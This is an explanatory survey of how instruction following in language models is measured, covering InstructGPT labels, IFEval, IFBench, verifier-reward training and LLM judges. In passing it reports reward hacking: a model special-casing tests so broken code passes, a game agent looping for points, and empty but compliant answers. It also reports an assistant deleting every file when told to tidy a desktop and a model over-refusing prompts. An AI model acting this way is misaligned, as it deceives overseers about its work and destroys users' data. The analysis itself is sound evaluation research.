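# Measuring how well language models follow instructions

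## What it means to measure instruction following

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a person asks in ordinary words. Researchers measure it by giving a model a set of prompts (the texts a user would type) and scoring its answers. Early language models had little of this ability, and developers had to add it by further training.

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Developers train it on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until its predictions are good. A model that predicts well can still be a poor assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a recipe for stuffed zucchini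 and told it to create a shopping list. GPT-3 instead added a step to the recipe, which was to bake uncovered for 20 to 25 minutes. When they asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing prompts. Both responses are reasonable predictions of how the text might continue.

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a model of this kind into one that answers prompts. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for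 straying far from the version trained by imitation.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that it mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had.

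### What the InstructGPT raters recorded

A rater might prefer one answer to another because it is clearer or more accurate, so a preference does not show whether either answer did what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also had raters score each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7 and mark yes or no on eleven further points, most of them about harm, such as violent content or bad advice. Two of the eleven concern instructions. Raters marked whether the answer "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task" and whether it satisfies a constraint in the instruction.

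Under this form, GPT-3's baking step fails the task outright. A three-paragraph answer to a question that ends "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" attempts the right task but misses a constraint. InstructGPT met explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 and missed the task entirely less often. The team had too few labels to compare models of different sizes with confidence, so it pooled the results across sizes. It also noticed, though it didn't count cases, that InstructGPT did worse when an instruction combined several constraints ("list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France") or fixed the number of sentences in a summary.

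These labels were a sensible beginning, and their weaknesses have shaped much of the later work. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the data usually don't show where raters would have disagreed. The final evaluation also told raters that truth and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks, so the headline preference figures combine instruction following with other qualities. The yes-or-no label for "constraint" could not record that an answer met two constraints out of three. The raters also had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that raters could misread what the user meant.

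### One prompt, four things to score

Suppose a nurse types this into her clinic's AI assistant: "Explain how vaccines work, for a leaflet. Use fewer than 200 words, include the word 'antibodies', and keep the tone reassuring."

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a prompt into a request, which is the task the user wants done, and constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet. Here the request is to explain how vaccines work, and the nurse has attached three constraints. A few lines of code can check the word limit and the required word, so these are verifiable constraints, and the code that checks them is a verifier. The third constraint is not verifiable in this way, because two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer is "reassuring". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large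 Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism of "write with a funny tone", which has no fixed standard.

The answer "Antibodies are your friends, so relax" meets every constraint, since it has six words, includes the required one, and is reassuring enough in tone, but it explains nothing. A 260-word explanation that any parent could understand serves the request but breaks the word limit. Response quality is how well an answer serves the request, apart from the constraints, and a test that scores only constraints cannot detect a lack of it. Yoon and colleagues found that leading models sometimes give empty answers like the first one to requests that they handle well without constraints.

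A user's intent goes beyond her request to include what she wants the instruction to achieve, even if she leaves it unsaid. The nurse presumably wants worried parents to read the leaflet and understand it. An accurate, soothing, 190-word text about antigen-presenting cells and clonal selection would meet her request as written but be too technical for the parents.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an agent that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person intends. It recalls King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Its modern example is a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The program went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

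A model can also read a request too liberally, rather than too literally. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives an example of each error. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. Rewriting an essay's argument is too liberal when the user asked for better flow, since they probably don't want new content. The document also lists standards that a user might never think to mention, such as staying in the programming language that the code already uses. Intent is hard to score because the evidence for it is mostly outside the prompt. A tester must either ask the user or invent a situation in which the intent is settled beforehand.

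Finally, a test may score whether the model keeps to standing rules. Suppose the clinic has configured its assistant never to name a commercial product and to end every patient text with the clinic's phone number. The nurse does not repeat these rules and may not know them. They apply to the leaflet and still apply forty messages later, when she wants a reminder about flu season. A standing policy is a document of such rules, which govern everything an assistant does, whatever the immediate request.

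Rules from one party can conflict with requests from another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, the developer of a product or the user, that each carries a level of authority, and that its models should prioritize "the letter and spirit" of the instruction with more authority. If the nurse asks for a leaflet without the phone number, an assistant that does as she asks has followed one instruction and broken another. The tester must decide whose instruction counts before judging whether the assistant complied.

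### Who or what does the grading

A person can judge all four of these things, at least in principle, and can notice a failure that no one anticipated. But Zhou and colleagues describe human grading as slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. As an example of the last problem, the InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test, worked from detailed written guidance and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

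A verifier takes very little compute to run and gives the same result every time. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues limited their IFEval test to instructions that a program can check. In the nurse's prompt, however, a verifier can check only two of the three constraints, and it can't check whether the response fulfills the request. Verifiers can also get easy cases wrong. If a user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails the answer because of the asterisks used for bold.

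The result of a word-count test also depends on what the verifier counts. The verifier in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts anything separated by spaces as a word, and it includes headings and introductory phrases. Another verifier might reasonably leave them out, so the same answer could pass one test and fail the other.

Their main finding is that the wording of a length requirement affects how often models meet it. They took 100 short tasks, each with a required length of between 5 and 12 words, and worded the requirement in several ways while keeping the task, the target and the verifier fixed. Pooled over eleven models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced a correct count 49.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negative phrasing explains only part of the gap. On a panel of nine models,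 a positive sentence that put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") lowered the rate from 54.9% to 36.7%.

The ranking of the models also changed. Under "Use no word count except N", almost a quarter of the model pairs that had a clear order swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. So even with an exact verifier, the score reflects both how well a model can hit a word count and how well it handles one particular wording of the instruction, and a test that uses one wording per constraint cannot separate the two.

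An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's answer. It can assess whether an answer is "reassuring", and it costs far less than a person. But judges make mistakes, and researchers use separate tests to measure how often. Yoon and colleagues note that verdicts also vary with the choice of judge, and in one comparison they averaged the scores of three judges. Many researchers now combine judges with verifiers. In *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), for instance, verifiers check "hard" constraints such as length and format, and an LLM judge checks "soft" ones such as style. On the nurse's prompt, this arrangement would cover all three constraints but would not score the request itself unless someone told the judge to.

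The remaining method suits agents, which are models that act through software tools, such as by sending emails, editing files or changing bookings. The tester builds a simulated environment, such as a mock office with its own files and calendar, and lets the agent work in it. A program then compares the final state of the environment with the state the instruction called for. The agent's own report does not count, so an agent that reports a booking fails if the calendar is empty. Building the environment takes a lot of work, and the tester has to decide in advance which final states are acceptable.

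That decision is the weak point. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. A test that checks only whether the desktop is empty would pass this. Askell and colleagues describe a similar case in programming, where a user wants code edited "so the tests don't fail" and the model writes code that recognises the tests and treats them specially, so every test passes but the program is still broken. A tester can guard against such cases by checking more of the final state, such as whether the files still exist somewhere, or by reading the record of what the agent did, but only for shortcuts the tester has thought of.

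### From verdicts to a score

There are two usual ways to turn a grader's yes-or-no verdicts into a score. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all constraints that the answers met. The prompt-level pass rate is the share of prompts on which the answer met every constraint. Zhou and colleagues report both, as "instruction-level" and "prompt-level" accuracy.

Here is a made-up set of four prompts and one model's answers to them.

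| Prompt | Constraints | Met | Share met | All met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine leaflet | 3 | 3 | 100% | yes |
| Thank-you note | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| Slogan | 1 | 0 | 0% | no |
| Product description | 5 | 4 | 80% | no |

The answers met 8 of 10 constraints, so the constraint-level pass rate is 80%. Two of the four answers met all their constraints, so the prompt-level pass rate is 50%. The 50% matters to a shop whose website rejects any product description with a single fault. A developer who wants to know which kinds of constraint the model tends to fail will learn more from the individual verdicts behind the 80%, though half of them come from the product description, so that one answer strongly affects the rate. Even if the vaccine leaflet in the table is the six-word answer about friendly antibodies, it counts as a full pass in both rates.

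The prompt-level pass rate also depends on how many constraints each prompt contains. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 73% of prompts with three constraints (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and about 35% of prompts with ten. A difference between a model's prompt-level scores on two tests may therefore reflect only the number of constraints per prompt.

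Researchers do not agree on the names of these measures. *Replay Failures as Successes* uses the all-or-nothing rule, which counts an instruction as followed only if the answer meets every constraint. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), "prompt-level" accuracy is the percentage of constraints that each answer meets, averaged over all answers. That average is 70% for the four answers in the table, so the same answers could get a "prompt-level" score of 50% on one test and 70% on another.

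## IFEval: instructions a program can check

IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval) is a set of 541 prompts with a program that grades the answers. Zhou and colleagues at Google and Yale published it in November 2023. Model developers commonly report scores on it, and many later tests of verifiable constraints copy its design.

IFEval uses verifiable constraints, such as "write 450 to 500 words", because human raters are expensive and inconsistent, and LLM judges can be wrong. If a prompt asks for detailed reasoning "but do not overexplain", either kind of grader would have to guess when detail becomes overexplaining.

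### Twenty-five types of constraint

Zhou and colleagues list 25 types of instruction in nine groups. They chose types that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications, so the list includes some that are easy to verify but rare in practice. Most types have blanks to fill, so a single type such as "at most N words" can produce many constraints. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each type occurs in the 541 prompts, and the last column below adds up those counts.

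| Group | Types | What a prompt may ask for | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Include "festival" and "river"; avoid "fuel"; use the letter c at least 60 times | 163 |
| Format | 6 | Exactly 4 bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; the whole answer in JSON (a data format that software can read) | 157 |
| Length | 4 | At least 400 words; fewer than 6 sentences; 4 paragraphs, with "elm" as the first word of the last | 143 |
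| Letter case | 3 | All capitals; no capitals; at least 15 words in capitals | 89 |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase; put the whole answer in quotation marks | 67 |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas | 66 |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering; give two answers with six asterisks between them | 65 |
| Content | 2 | Add a postscript; leave at least 12 placeholders such as [address] | 53 |
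| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean | 31 |

IFEval's prompts contain 834 constraints, about one and a half per prompt. The most common is a ban on commas, which appears in 66 prompts, while only ten prompts require the model to choose from a list of fixed answers.

Such prompts are easy to write by adding constraints to the end of a request like "write an essay", but Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this method. The constraints may conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another fewer than 20 words. The prompts would also sound alike, so a high score might show only that a model can handle one phrasing.

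IFEval's creators began by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request. They then used few-shot prompting to find illogical prompts, which they removed. In few-shot prompting, a language model is shown a few worked examples of a task before it is given new cases. They used the same technique to rephrase the remaining prompts, then read and edited every prompt by hand. Of the 541 resulting prompts, 305 have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three.

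Some of these prompts resemble what a person might type. In one, a user requests a letter to a company that has refused a refund, and the letter must include "trust", "policy" and four other words. Others have instructions that were obviously chosen at random. One requires an article on the morphology of Ukrainian in 200 words or less, with the letter c appearing at least 60 times. Another requires a cover letter in lower case that uses the letter j at least 20 times.

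### Strict and loose scoring

A plain text comparison can produce a false negative, meaning it fails an answer that did what the user asked. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model ends it with "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*". The answer fails because of the asterisks, which only make the sentence bold.

Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also accepts the answer if it passes after small clean-ups, of which there are three:

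- remove the asterisks that mark bold and italic type;
- remove the first line, in case it is an opening such as "Sure, here it is:";
- remove the last line, in case it is a closing such as "Hope it helps."

The program can apply or skip each of the three clean-ups, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the answer, including the untouched one. The constraint counts as met if any version meets it. The cake email passes once the asterisks are removed. If the model had added "Hope it helps." on a new line below the postscript, the email would pass only with both the asterisks and the last line removed. This is why the program also tries combinations of clean-ups. A loose score can never be lower than the strict one, because the untouched answer is one of the eight versions.

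Loose scoring can also make the opposite error and pass an answer that breaks the instruction. If the limit is 100 words, a 105-word answer with a ten-word introduction on its first line passes, because removing that line leaves 95 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of such false positives with word counts and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Under loose scoring, an answer can pass every constraint even if no single version of it meets them all, because the program looks for a passing version separately for each constraint. One IFEval prompt asks for at least 60 sentences but fewer than 600 words. An answer might have exactly 60 sentences and 605 words, with a ten-word sentence as its first line. The full answer meets the sentence constraint. Removing the first line leaves 59 sentences and 595 words, which meets the word constraint, so the answer passes both.

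### The first scores and the hardest constraints

Zhou and colleagues tested two models that were then on the market, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S (the S stands for "small").

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Constraint-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Constraint-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 55.8% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

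Under strict scoring, GPT-4 met every constraint on 416 of the 541 prompts and PaLM 2 S on 233. The team cautions against comparing the two directly because they differ greatly in size. Loose scoring passed 13 of the 125 prompts GPT-4 had failed and 21 of the 308 PaLM 2 S had failed, so stray bold marks and polite openings explain few of the failures.

IFEval gives each model four scores, so it matters which one a developer quotes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict prompt-level rate and notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 do the same. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made tests, has a version of IFEval that also reports a "final accuracy", the average of all four scores. GPT-4's launch score would be 81.3% by that measure, more than four points above its strict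 prompt-level score for the same answers.

The fullest figures on which constraints are hard come from later models. *Eureka* (2024), a Microsoft evaluation of nine language models, found scores near 100% on the content group and on the language of the answer, but below 80% on keyword and length constraints. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the others on the language constraint, and the evaluators found from reading its answers that it refused those prompts more often. The verifier records only that the answer was in the wrong language, so the score doesn't distinguish a refusal from an inability to write in, for example, Korean.

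Accuracy differs more between individual instruction types than between groups of types. Dong and colleagues averaged results from six newer models, including GPT-5, and found 99% accuracy on adding a title and on leaving placeholders, but 74% on letter counts and 80% on writing entirely in capitals. They suspect that tokenization causes the trouble with capitals and word counts, because a token need not match a word or a letter, but they did not test this. The explanation would fit the pattern, since a model has to add a title only once, while a letter count depends on every word it writes.

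### What the verifier leaves out

Zhou and colleagues give a sample prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and ends with "Use less than 487 words." The sample answer, "(1) Name: John Gamgee (2) Location: London, England (3) Year: 1876", passes because it has eleven words.

The answer is good, but the verifier checks only whether it stays within the word limit. An answer that named Napoleon would pass, and so would "I don't know". The limit also hardly tests compliance, because few people or models would write 487 words in reply to a question like this.

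The example prompt in Inspect Evals shows the same gap on a longer task. The user asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program counts the words and highlights and checks for commas. It doesn't compare the summary with the page, so a model without web access could make up every fact about Raymond and still pass.

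Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their own extension of it assesses the task in the prompt. They consider this acceptable because a response must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is a fair defence, but meeting the constraints is not sufficient, so GPT-4's score of 76.9% is roughly a ceiling on the share of prompts it handled properly. The true share could be a good deal lower, depending partly on how often models give the kind of empty but compliant answer that Yoon and colleagues describe.

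### Is such a test worth having?

Verifiers are useful mostly because they are inexpensive to run and always give the same verdict on the same answer. They also avoid the biases of a judge, which matters because, as Dussolle and colleagues note, a model acting as judge may favour its own writing. Failures are easy to diagnose because the program reports which constraint the answer missed. These constraints matter in some settings, such as when software expects JSON and may break if a friendly sentence comes before the data.

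However, a faulty prompt or setting can make the program's verdict wrong. Dong and colleagues found a small number of such cases among the 541 prompts and corrected them for their own experiments. One prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the program could count only the letters a to z. Another tells the model to use the letter o at least six times, but the program was set to require fewer than six, so it passed only the models that disobeyed. A third tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas, which is impossible.

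A more basic objection is that the constraints are artificial. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* criticises tests whose constraints are easy to measure but have little to do with real use, citing IFEval's rule about how many words should be in capitals. It also faults these tests for putting few constraints in each prompt, because business software may impose many at once and the constraints can interfere with one another.

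Dussolle and colleagues accept that a demand for exactly nine uses of the letter j seems unnatural, but they defend it as a way to find what models still struggle with, which may in turn point to realistic tasks that would give them trouble. I'm convinced that odd constraints are good at exposing weaknesses, but not that those weaknesses point to trouble with realistic tasks. It would take separate evidence to show that a model that improves at counting j's also improves at anything a user would notice.

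## IFBench: constraint types the models have not practised

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and developers have trained models on those types. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a study of training rewards, uses a public set of 56,339 training prompts whose constraints all come from IFEval's list. A model trained on such a set may score very well on IFEval without getting better at following instructions with other types of constraint.

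Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found signs of this while developing a family of open models, described in *Tulu 3* (2024). They built a test that closely resembled IFEval in structure but replaced its 25 constraint types with 52 new verifiable ones. Their model with 8 billion parameters scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the new test. They also trained a version of the model without one block of synthetic training examples. It scored 53.6% on IFEval, compared with 72.8% for the version trained with the block, but the two versions scored almost the same on the new test (18.0% and 17.6%).

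### Fifty-eight new types

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (July 2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues expanded that test into IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint in seven categories. Some came from language model users, who described constraints they had tried, and the team wrote others to cover particular skills.

| Category | Types | What a prompt may ask for |
|---|---|---|
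| Format | 14 | An emoji at the end of every sentence; no spaces anywhere in the answer |
| Words | 13 | Each word starting with the next letter of the alphabet; only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | At least a given number of different people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Each sentence longer than the last by a fixed number of words |
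| Copy | 3 | Repeat the words between two given positions in the prompt |

The eleven custom types are complete prompts. For the other types, IFBench adds constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. It uses only requests held out of WildChat's public release, so that developers could not have trained on them by accident. People then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code, for example, makes no sense on a request for a summary.

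The finished test has 300 prompts. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, count 256 with one constraint and 44 with two. That is an average of about 1.15 constraints per prompt, compared with about 1.5 in IFEval, so if models do worse on IFBench, it is not because they have more constraints to meet at once.

IFBench uses strict and loose scoring, as IFEval does, and has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraint arrive together. In the rewrite setting, the model receives the request, an answer to it, and then a new message asking it to rewrite that answer to meet the constraint.

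When IFBench was released, models scored much lower on it than on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models score above 80% on IFEval, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models of early 2025, scored below 50% on IFBench, as did Claude 4 Sonnet. IFBench soon became a standard test. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used model-evaluation platform, uses only IFBench to assess instruction following.

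### Rewarding a model for passing verifiers

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether training could close the gap. They wrote another 29 types of constraint, called IFTrain, for models to practise on, and kept the 58 test types out of the training data. They took ordinary requests from a public training set and added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, using a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 of these prompts.

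In verifier-reward training, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt. Verifiers check each answer, and its reward is the total weight of the constraints it meets. The training algorithm compares the 16 answers and makes the model more likely to write answers like those with higher rewards. If a prompt has three equally weighted constraints and most answers meet two, the few that meet all three get an above-average reward, so the model moves towards them. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

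A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight graphics processors. The table gives scores before and after training. A "base" model has had no instruction tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues could not test the base models before training because these had no set format for conversation.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.2% | 44.6% |
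| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |

The base models did better than the tuned ones on IFBench but not on IFEval. The team had trained the base models to write out their reasoning before answering, and it credits the reasoning for the difference.

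These are large gains, but part of the improvement on IFBench may come from practice on very similar constraints. IFTrain has a constraint that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires ten. Both include a constraint to place a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in nearly the same words. One IFTrain constraint is to copy the text between two character positions, and IFBench has the same task with word positions. The two lists are nominally separate, but the skills overlap, so a rise from 25% to 45% overstates how well the training carries over to truly new kinds of constraints.

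A comparison with another training method supports this reading. The team used the same verifiers to build pairs of answers, one that met every constraint and one that did not, and trained Tulu 3 to prefer the first. Under strict scoring, this method reached 79.7% on IFEval, against 89.7% for verifier-reward training on the same prompts. On IFBench, the two methods reached 29.3% and 30.6%. Nearly all of the advantage of verifier-reward training was therefore on the constraint types that the model had practised.

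### What the training carries over to

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data in several ways. In one experiment, they trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25 IFEval types, but IFBench scores depended much less on how many of them the model had trained on.

Another experiment varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. Training with up to five or six worked better than training with up to three. IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two, so training on prompts with more constraints than the test prompts have seems to help.

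The numbers in a constraint also affect how well training transfers. For a limit on the number of sentences, the team trained one model on limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20. Models trained on separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better. Practising "at most 30 sentences" therefore does not fully teach a model to follow "at most 10 sentences", even though that change is much smaller than the change from IFEval's constraints to IFBench's.

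The team also left out one IFEval category at a time from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most, while leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference. Tulu 3 had little left to learn about format and letter case, so these results don't show that it picked up those skills from the other categories. Before this training, it already scored 94.2% on format and 82.9% on letter case, compared with 68.6% on length.

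IFBench's rewrite prompts ask a model to fix an existing answer so that it meets a constraint, while its single-turn prompts ask for an answer that meets the constraint from the start. After training on single-turn prompts, the tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 45.9% on single-turn prompts and 71.7% on rewrite prompts. The base version scored 55.8% on single-turn prompts and 50.0% on rewrite prompts. Training on rewrite prompts alone lowered the tuned model's single-turn score to 34.7%, while training on a mixture of both kinds raised it to 54.8%.

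Studies by other groups suggest that the benefits of this training do not extend far beyond constraints that a program can check. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five settings on the data released with IFBench. The models' average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but on three tests that use LLM judges and checklists, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On one of these tests, scores for format requirements rose in four of the five settings, while scores for requirements about wording fell in all five. The training also lowered the quality of the answers.

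Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested models on drafting a document from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. Training on IFTrain barely improved the models' scores on this task and lowered their scores on a harder checklist test that experts wrote.

Wei and colleagues found that verifier-reward training on instructions made two models more likely to begin a maths answer with the result instead of working through the steps. The models then reached the correct answer less often, even over many attempts. Training on maths alone had a milder effect on instruction following. It raised the share of passing IFBench answers by 3.2 points in one model and 1.6 in the other, but it reduced the number of IFBench prompts that each model could pass at least once in 32 attempts. The team ran each training configuration only once, so the smaller of these differences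 may be due to chance.

### Unfamiliar or simply harder?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two tests that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they do well on the kinds of example they have practised without gaining the wider skill. But besides being new, many of IFBench's constraints are harder than IFEval's, because the team deliberately included challenging ones. A model can obey a ban on commas by avoiding a single character, but to use only words of prime length it has to control the length of every word, which a person would find hard too.

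Results from a later test fit the idea that some constraint types are inherently harder. *ComplexIF* (2026), which uses IFBench's constraints in longer conversations, compared 14 models and found that the categories had a similar order of difficulty for each. The sentence and custom categories were among the three hardest for every model, and the ratio category was among the two easiest. If unfamiliarity alone explained the low scores, the order should differ more between developers, because their training data differ. This is only weak evidence, however, since developers may have neglected the same categories. The results also show that difficulty is hard to judge in advance, because Pyatkin and colleagues had used a ratio constraint, two statements for every question, as their example of a challenging one.

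The strongest evidence for overfitting comes from comparing versions of a model that differ only in training. In the Tulu 3 experiment, the block of data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but left the score on unfamiliar constraints unchanged. Difficulty cannot explain this, because both versions took the same two tests. The claim that practice on IFEval's types inflates IFEval scores is therefore well supported, but the size of the inflation is uncertain. A gap of 40 or 50 points between the two tests combines overfitting with difficulty. One way to separate them would be to test a model that had practised IFBench's own 58 types as thoroughly as others have practised IFEval's. Any remaining gap would then be due to difficulty.

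### Keeping the constraint type and changing the prompt

Two other studies avoid this problem by keeping familiar types of constraint and changing the prompt around them. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which expands each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, made up of the original and nine variants written by a language model. For example, if the original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, three variants reword it. Three more add a constraint that the verifier does not check, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The last three change a detail, for instance to "around 450 words", and the verifier is changed to match. Another model checked the variants for faults. In a test on 900 prompts with planted errors, it caught 898.

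The main score, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten prompts. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on reliable@10. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. The ranking also changed, and Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open models on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10. Rewording lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed details and 86.5% for added constraints.

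These drops look dramatic partly because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in only about 66% of groups. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher because its failures cluster in certain groups. GPT-5 could even have done as well on the average variant as on the originals. If it failed only one prompt in each of the 21.6% of groups it didn't fully pass, it passed about 98% of all prompts. So IFEval++ shows that models are inconsistent, which matters to anyone who relies on them, but reliable@10 can't show that they have memorised IFEval's prompts.

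In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Even raising the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts that it had passed.

Their training results agree with those from IFBench. Training on close variants of IFEval's prompts steadily raised a small model's reliable@10 score, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. Letting Qwen3-4B try each prompt three times, with a program to pick out a passing answer, also helped, and it overtook every open model that had only one attempt. Many of its failures were on prompts that it could sometimes get right.

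Zhan and colleagues changed even less, since their October 2026 audit varies only the wording of the constraint. Beyond the exact word counts, where "avoid" wordings cut success sharply, they tried three other constraints on six models:

| Constraint | Plain wording | Prohibition ("do not ...") | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
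| Reply only in JSON with given fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Negative wording made the keyword constraint much harder, the range constraint slightly harder, and the JSON constraint easier, so it does not make constraints harder in general. Models mostly failed the keyword constraint by leaving the keyword out. In a panel of seven models, the share of answers without it rose from 22.8% under the plain wording to 58.9% under the "avoid" wording, possibly because some models read the instruction as a ban on the word itself.

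The wordings might have been unclear, so the team asked five people to read the ones for exact word counts. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, as did the plain version. The models still followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain version. The same doubt about wording applies to IFBench, which generally states each of its 58 constraint types in only one way.

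## LLMBar and IF-RewardBench: testing the models that act as judges

Verifiers cannot check open-ended instructions such as "use a warm tone", so tests that include them usually use an LLM judge. Their scores therefore depend on how well the judge evaluates answers.

### Single scores, pairs and win rates

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main methods for using language models as judges. Its MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up tells the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

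A judge giving a single score reads one answer, writes a short explanation and rates the answer from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Single scores need one reading per answer, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may change more than pairwise results when the tester switches judges.

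Neither method isolates instruction following. The pairwise prompt tells the judge to pick the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better", then to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Its verdict reflects all of these qualities together, as the InstructGPT preferences did.

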